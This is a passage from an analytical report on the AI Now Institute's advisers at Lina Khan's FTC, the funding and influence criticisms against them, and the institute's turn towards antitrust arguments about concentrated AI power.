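Fox News also wrote that the FTC had "effectively tapped AI Now's entire organization", because everyone on the institute's team page had advised the agency. But Fox News looked at the page in 2023, after AI Now had left New York University and Kak and West had taken over. The page does not show what share of the institute's staff the FTC recruited in 2021.

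The report's main criticism was about funding. AI Now's website listed four donors: the Ford Foundation; the Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros; and the Omidyar Network and Luminate, both established by Pierre and Pam Omidyar. Ford, Open Society and the Omidyar Network had also funded the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust group whose former leader, Sarah Miller, became Khan's chief of staff.

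Shared donors are evidence that Khan recruited from a network of like-minded organisations. Fox News did not report that any donor had asked the FTC for a decision or told an adviser what to recommend. Open Society defended its grantees as a voice for people whom policymakers too often exclude. The American Economic Liberties Project said it took no corporate donations and was glad that the FTC was hiring people committed to its mission rather than "former Amazon and Meta lobbyists". AI Now did not respond to Fox News, and the FTC declined to comment.

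### The biometric policy statement

Fox News also suggested that AI Now had influenced the FTC from outside. In April 2023 the institute published a report calling for stricter regulation of biometric data. About a month later, the FTC adopted a policy statement on unfair or deceptive uses of consumers' biometric information.

The timing is weak evidence, because the FTC was working on the subject long before AI Now's report. It had announced its case against Everalbum over facial recognition in January 2021, before Khan or the three advisers arrived. Alvaro Bedoya, an expert on facial recognition, had since become a commissioner. A month is also a short time to draft a policy statement and get the commissioners' approval, so work on it had probably begun before the report came out. Fox News appears to date the start of the FTC's rulemaking on automated decisions to the same month, but the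 agency opened it in August 2022.

Kak could have influenced the statement in another way, since biometrics was one of her subjects and she may have worked on it while at the FTC. That would have been a normal part of an adviser's job, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

### What the investigations produced

House Republicans, then in the minority, opened their own inquiry on 19 October 2022. James Comer and his colleagues asked Khan for documents showing how the FTC kept unpaid advisers out of policy and legal work, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022). Murphy (2022), in *Khan defends use of unpaid consultants*, reported that Khan defended the practice in December but did not provide everything the Republicans wanted on communications with the president.

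The subject came up again in July 2023, when Khan testified before the House Judiciary Committee, by then under Republican control. According to *Five Takeaways from Lina Khan’s House Judiciary Testimony*, from the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, Representative Jeff Van Drew "stumped" Khan with basic questions about how often she was in touch with the consultants and what they were working on. Hageman was a Republican on the committee, so this is an opponent's account. Van Drew also entered into the record an article in which Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group, said Khan had "handpicked" the consultants, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2023).

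In October 2024, Republican staff on the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability published a 59-page report, *The Federal Trade Commission Under Chair Lina Khan*. They accused Khan of sidelining career staff and violating ethical standards, but none of their eight key findings mentions the unpaid consultants. The senators' letter of August 2022 did not name any consultants. Fox News named Whittaker, Kak and West but did not accuse any of them of breaking a rule.

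## Did the FTC period turn AI Now towards antitrust and concentrated power?

Whittaker and West had both written about corporate power before their FTC appointments, so AI Now's concern with it did not come from the FTC period. But that period probably did affect what the institute asked governments to do. Before 2022, AI Now mostly wanted limits on particular uses of AI and more scrutiny of companies' systems. From 2023 it also wanted agencies to block mergers and Congress to separate the largest companies' lines of business. The effect of the FTC period is hard to isolate because ChatGPT appeared, AI Now's leadership changed and antitrust became a popular cause at about the same time.

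### AI Now on corporate power before the appointments

West came to the subject through the history of surveillance. West (2019), in *Data Capitalism*, traced the technologies that companies use to track people and argued that turning data into a commodity redistributes power unequally. Market structure was only one of her interests. At AI Now she also worked on diversity and inclusion in technical communities, according to The Radical AI Podcast's *Racism and Sexism in AI Technology?*

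In June 2019, Whittaker gave the House science committee a broad account of the institute's work. Her written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Whittaker, 2019), described research on AI's rapid spread through areas such as criminal justice and health care. The MacArthur Foundation, which funded AI Now, summarised her message as a warning that AI can entrench bias. According to the foundation, the institute recommended more assessment of AI's impact, more transparency and systems of accountability. Such measures show the public what a company's system does but do not change the company's market position.

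AI Now's 2018 annual report, which Whittaker and West wrote with eight colleagues, came much closer to the FTC's work by recommending that consumer protection agencies apply truth-in-advertising law to AI products. The institute was therefore asking regulators to use existing law on AI three years before the FTC hired anyone from AI Now.

The clearest precursor of AI Now's later position is Whittaker's essay "The Steep Cost of Capture", which came out in late 2021, as she was joining the FTC. She argued that AI's advances over the previous decade had depended on data and computing power that a few companies controlled. Academics needed access to those resources, which gave the companies influence over the people best placed to criticise them. She addressed her conclusions mainly to scholars and organised workers rather than to antitrust enforcers.

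### The argument of "Confronting Tech Power"

On 11 April 2023, AI Now published *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and West, 2023), its first major report after the FTC period. The report called the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry "the core problem that AI presents". Whittaker and Alejandro Calcaño, another AI Now researcher who had advised the FTC, contributed research and edits.

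Kak and West identified three advantages of the largest companies:

- **Data.** A company that watches more people's behaviour can build better consumer products with AI, and it can buy other companies to get more data.
- **Computing power.** Training and running large models takes expensive chips, data centres and scarce specialists. Only a few companies own this infrastructure, and most start-ups rent it from them.
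- **Geopolitics.** Governments increasingly treat the companies as national assets in a race with China, which makes officials reluctant to restrain them.

Kak and West treated the companies' reach across many markets as a separate source of power that links the others. A company that owns a search engine, office software and data centres can train a model on its own machines, using what it learns from people's searches, and then put the model into software that millions of offices already use. The new users bring in more data and more money for data centres. A rival start-up may have to rent computers from the same company and pay it for search data. As an example of such dependence, they cited Microsoft's threat to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers who were developing potential competitors to GPT-4.

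The report's account of past mergers explains its call for enforcers to look beyond prices. When Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick for $3.1 billion, Google's privacy policy barred it from combining its own data with data from other websites. The FTC allowed the purchase. In 2016, when Google had more market power and less reason to fear that users would leave, it dropped the restriction. It could then combine its data about each user into one profile, which made its advertising more valuable and made it harder for publishers to track their own readers.

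Facebook bought Onavo, which offered a VPN, and used its traffic data to track the growth of competing apps. According to Kak and West, those data played a significant part in Facebook's decision to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. Regulators who asked only whether the Onavo purchase would raise prices would have missed this effect.

### The remedies

Most of the structural remedies in the report were already under discussion in Washington. The table lists the main ones, based on the report and its antitrust chapter, AI Now Institute's *Antitrust and Competition*.

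| Remedy | How it would work | Earlier proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review that counts data | Agencies could oppose a purchase because of the data it would bring | Revision of merger guidelines, begun by the FTC and Justice Department in January 2022 |
| Burden of proof on dominant platforms | A platform would have to show that a purchase was not anticompetitive | Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, 2021 |
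| Separate lines of business | A platform could not own businesses that gave it a conflict of interest with its users | Ending Platform Monopolies Act, 2021 |
| Ban on self-preferencing | Amazon, for example, could not rank its own goods above those of other sellers | American Innovation and Choice Online Act, 2021 |
| Portability and interoperability | Users could move their data, and rival services could connect to the platform | ACCESS Act, 2021 |

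The bills came out of a House investigation of digital markets that Khan had worked on before she joined the FTC. Congress passed only two smaller measures from the package, on merger filing fees and on where states can bring antitrust cases. The other bills had lapsed by the time AI Now called for the whole package to become law.

These were proposals for online platforms in general. AI Now added the argument that they were also AI policy, because the same companies controlled what AI developers needed. It made a similar argument about privacy law, saying that limiting the data a company may collect protects the people concerned, but also reduces the company's advantage over rivals and can make some AI systems impossible to build.

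Kak and West also moved the institute's emphasis away from audits, in which someone tests an AI system for errors or bias. In 2019 AI Now had recommended more assessment of AI's effects. Kak and West wrote that audits and impact assessments should not be the main policy response, because they leave others to find the harm a company has done. They wanted companies to show that a product was safe before release, as drug makers must. This change had started before the FTC period, with Whittaker's 2020 warning to Congress about technical audits.

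On generative AI, the report's approach was close to the FTC's. It said that companies already had to obey laws on consumer protection, discrimination, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and that talk of starting from scratch helped the industry by delaying enforcement. It cited an FTC post on how the agency could act against AI tools that enabled fraud, caused substantial injury or came with false claims. West repeated the point in July 2023, telling MIT Technology Review that the "more straightforward path" was to start with existing laws, according to the AI Now Institute. The institute still wanted new laws but objected to waiting for them.

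### What Kak and West said about their time at the FTC

Kak and West wrote in the report that their experience in government "helped clarify the path for the work ahead". This gives the FTC modest credit, since "clarify" implies that they already had a direction. They did not list particular lessons or identify a proposal that came from their time there.

In the same passage they wrote that ChatGPT appeared in their last month at the agency. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, so they must have left at the end of that month or in December. They were therefore still at the FTC when it opened the commercial surveillance rulemaking in August, although that does not show that they worked on it. Much of the agency's overhaul of competition policy also took place during their last year there. The FTC began revising the merger guidelines in January 2022, and in November it adopted a broader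 interpretation of its power over unfair methods of competition. AI Now's antitrust chapter cites both changes.

West herself also appears to have worked on competition at the FTC. The host of Bloomberg Intelligence's podcast *Artificial Intelligence’s Antitrust Concerns*, recorded in July 2024, introduced her as having worked on "competition and consumer protection issues" there. He did not name any cases, and she did not describe what she had learned at the agency.

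The report's footnotes show further connections to the FTC. The first cites Michael Atleson, who drafted the June 2022 report to Congress. Another cites that report as evidence that AI cannot fix content moderation. Kak and West also referred to a speech on antitrust and workers' power by Elizabeth Wilkins, who had headed the FTC office where they worked. She gave it less than two weeks before they published. They evidently still followed their former colleagues' work closely, though anyone could have read these documents.

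The FTC's influence is most plausible in the practical parts of the antitrust chapter. AI Now paid attention to filing fees, underfunded merger teams and the years a case can spend in court. It also favoured rules that would save agency staff work, such as making a dominant company prove that its merger was harmless. These are natural concerns for people who have worked inside an enforcement agency, and they are largely absent from "The Steep Cost of Capture". But they were also familiar to many antitrust campaigners who had never worked for Khan.

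### Other reasons for the change

Greater independence could also explain the turn, but not why AI Now chose merger control over other ways to limit corporate power. The institute may have become freer to criticise the industry when it left New York University in 2022 and relied on foundations rather than companies for money. Kak and West complained in 2023 that universities were shutting down critical research centres. But Whittaker wrote her attack on corporate influence over research while she was still at the university, so the argument did not require independence.

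The change of leadership explains more of the shift than the FTC period does. Kak had worked on competition policy at Mozilla and on net neutrality in India before she joined AI Now. Net neutrality rests on much the same principle as the ban on self-preferencing by online marketplaces and app stores. Once Kak became one of the institute's two leaders, some shift towards competition policy was likely even without the FTC.

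ChatGPT made AI Now's case easier to explain. Kak and West cited estimates that it cost $3 million a month to run and that the computing for PaLM, a Google language model, had cost about $20 million. Such costs raised the question of who could afford to compete. The argument was older than ChatGPT, since Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had warned in their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that the high cost of large language models would leave their development and benefits to a small elite. Kak and West devoted a section to that paper.

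Khan may also have influenced AI Now more through her writing than through her management. The antitrust chapter cites four of her articles, published between 2017 and 2019, and uses them to discuss platform power, the separation of business lines and the weakness of a price-based test when services are free. The three advisers could have read these articles without working at the FTC. Interest in antitrust had also spread well beyond the agency. Sykes (2023), in *Antitrust Reform and Big Tech Firms*, wrote for Congress that antitrust had gone from a "mostly technocratic discipline" to a subject of general public interest, partly because of the rise of large technology companies.

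AI Now's tie with Khan also lasted beyond her term at the FTC. In June 2025, five months after she left, the institute hosted her in conversation with the journalist Karen Hao about Hao's book on OpenAI, according to AI Now Institute's *NYC Book Launch Empire of AI*. Khan and the institute were allies with similar views, which makes it harder to tell who influenced whom.

### The FTC moved in the same direction

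Most of the FTC's own work on competition in AI came after the advisers had left. In a June 2023 post on generative AI, FTC staff named data, skilled people and computing power as the essential inputs, and warned that companies controlling them could use that control against rivals. Kak and West had described the same three inputs in April. Because AI Now published first, it is unlikely to have simply taken its analysis of generative AI from the FTC's public work. The two may have influenced each other, or both may have applied the same antitrust ideas to a new product.

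The FTC went on to investigate the links between AI developers and cloud companies. On 25 January 2024, it held a summit on AI (FTC, 2024) and ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their investments and partnerships. In June 2024, Khan said that the agency needed to address monopoly threats early and that existing laws applied to AI, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Chair Comments on FTC Approach to AI* (2024).

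FTC staff published the results in January 2025. They found that the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could affect other companies' access to computing power and talent, make it more expensive for developers to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The staff did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

The agency continued on this course without Kak, West or Whittaker, which suggests that they were not essential to it, though they could have influenced it earlier. Khan was in charge throughout, and by then the FTC had its own technologists working with lawyers in both its competition and consumer protection bureaus.

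### AI Now's arguments since 2023

The institute's later work extended the 2023 argument to more parts of the AI industry. In "Computational Power and AI", published that September, Jai Vipra and West traced the supply of computing power from chip design and manufacture to cloud services, and described heavy concentration at each stage. David Gray Widder, Whittaker and West then examined "open" AI, models that outsiders can download, inspect and adapt to varying degrees. They argued that openness can make a model easier to study and reuse but does little by itself to spread power, because the largest companies still control computing power, data and routes to customers.

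West emphasized those routes to customers more in her Bloomberg Intelligence interview. She called them an "undercovered antitrust issue" and gave the example of Mistral, a French start-up that made a deal with Microsoft partly because it needed help reaching buyers. She also wanted enforcers to examine deals that give a large company some of the benefits of a takeover without a formal purchase, such as investments made in computing credits. These deals can fall below the threshold at which companies must notify the government of a merger.

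Yet when the host asked West which legislation was most pressing, she chose adequate funding for the enforcement agencies, a federal privacy law, and better protection for workers and whistleblowers, rather than an antitrust bill. Kak focused on data when she testified to the Senate that month, warning against a repeat of the industry's "extractive, invasive, and often predatory data practices", as quoted in *Amba Kak*. Antitrust had become an important part of AI Now's programme but had not replaced its other concerns.

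AI Now's programme has broadened since Khan left the FTC. Its 2025 report, "Artificial Power", described AI as a way for companies to gain power over workers and public institutions, and made worker organising a central remedy. The institute also helped bring together more than 100 organisations behind a People's AI Action Plan, which West described as putting people's needs ahead of corporate profits. *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State*, AI Now's introduction to an October 2025 interview with West, presents the government itself as an obstacle to competition.

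That theme continued in 2026. In The Nation's *Down With the AI Overlords*, West discussed AI's concentration of power among what the magazine's summary called "a handful of oligarchs". According to the AI Now Institute, its own Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari argued in June that Europe could not achieve independence in AI while it relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud services. Much of this work is aimed at legislators, workers and European governments. The FTC, under new leadership, was a less promising audience than it had been in 2023.

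### Is AI really so concentrated?

A strong objection to AI Now's argument is that AI has brought new competitors into markets that a few companies used to dominate. OpenAI and Anthropic have become leading developers without selling themselves to a larger company, whereas Kak and West's 2023 report called AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that generally competed to be acquired. In September 2025 a federal judge also treated AI chatbots as new competition for Google when he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

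AI Now replied that the judge had failed to examine the wider AI market properly. It argues more broadly that a successful developer can still depend on a larger company for money, computers and customers. The FTC's study of AI partnerships supports that argument. The study does not show that most start-ups will be acquired, and AI Now's case is stronger without that prediction.

Supporters of open models argue that if anyone can download a capable model, a small company can build on it without paying to train its own. In September 2022, ten industry associations made a related argument against holding developers of general-purpose AI liable under the European Union's AI Act, saying that this would severely harm open-source development. Kak and West replied that the associations' example, an individual who builds a free tool for reading documents, was a caricature of an industry that a few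 large companies dominated. They also pointed out that Google made its Android phone software relatively open and still gained great market power from it.

Open models remove a large cost, but a company that uses one must still find customers and run the model on computers it owns or rents. AI Now's reply is convincing for the largest models and for services with millions of users, but less so for small models that a business can run on its own machines.

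Private equity and venture capital firms complained that the threat of FTC action under Khan made it harder to sell the companies they had backed, according to Chicago Booth. Stricter merger control could reduce funding for new AI developers if investors expect to profit by selling them to large companies. AI Now sees reliance on such sales as a symptom of the problem, but blocking them would remove one way for investors to profit before another was in place.

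Technology companies also argued that antitrust action would help China. AI Now pointed out in its antitrust chapter that the 12 former national security officials who argued this all had financial ties to the industry. Those ties are a reason for caution but do not refute the argument. West gave a more substantial answer in 2024, when she told Bloomberg Intelligence that regulating such a "bloated" sector would produce more innovation and benefit more people.

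Finally, critics doubted that Khan's theories would succeed in court. The FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision and lost its challenge to an acquisition by Meta. These defeats matter for AI Now because it had urged enforcers to use existing laws. The institute expected some defeats. Its antitrust chapter quoted Jonathan Kanter, then the Justice Department's head of antitrust, as arguing that the law could adapt only if enforcers brought courts new kinds of cases.
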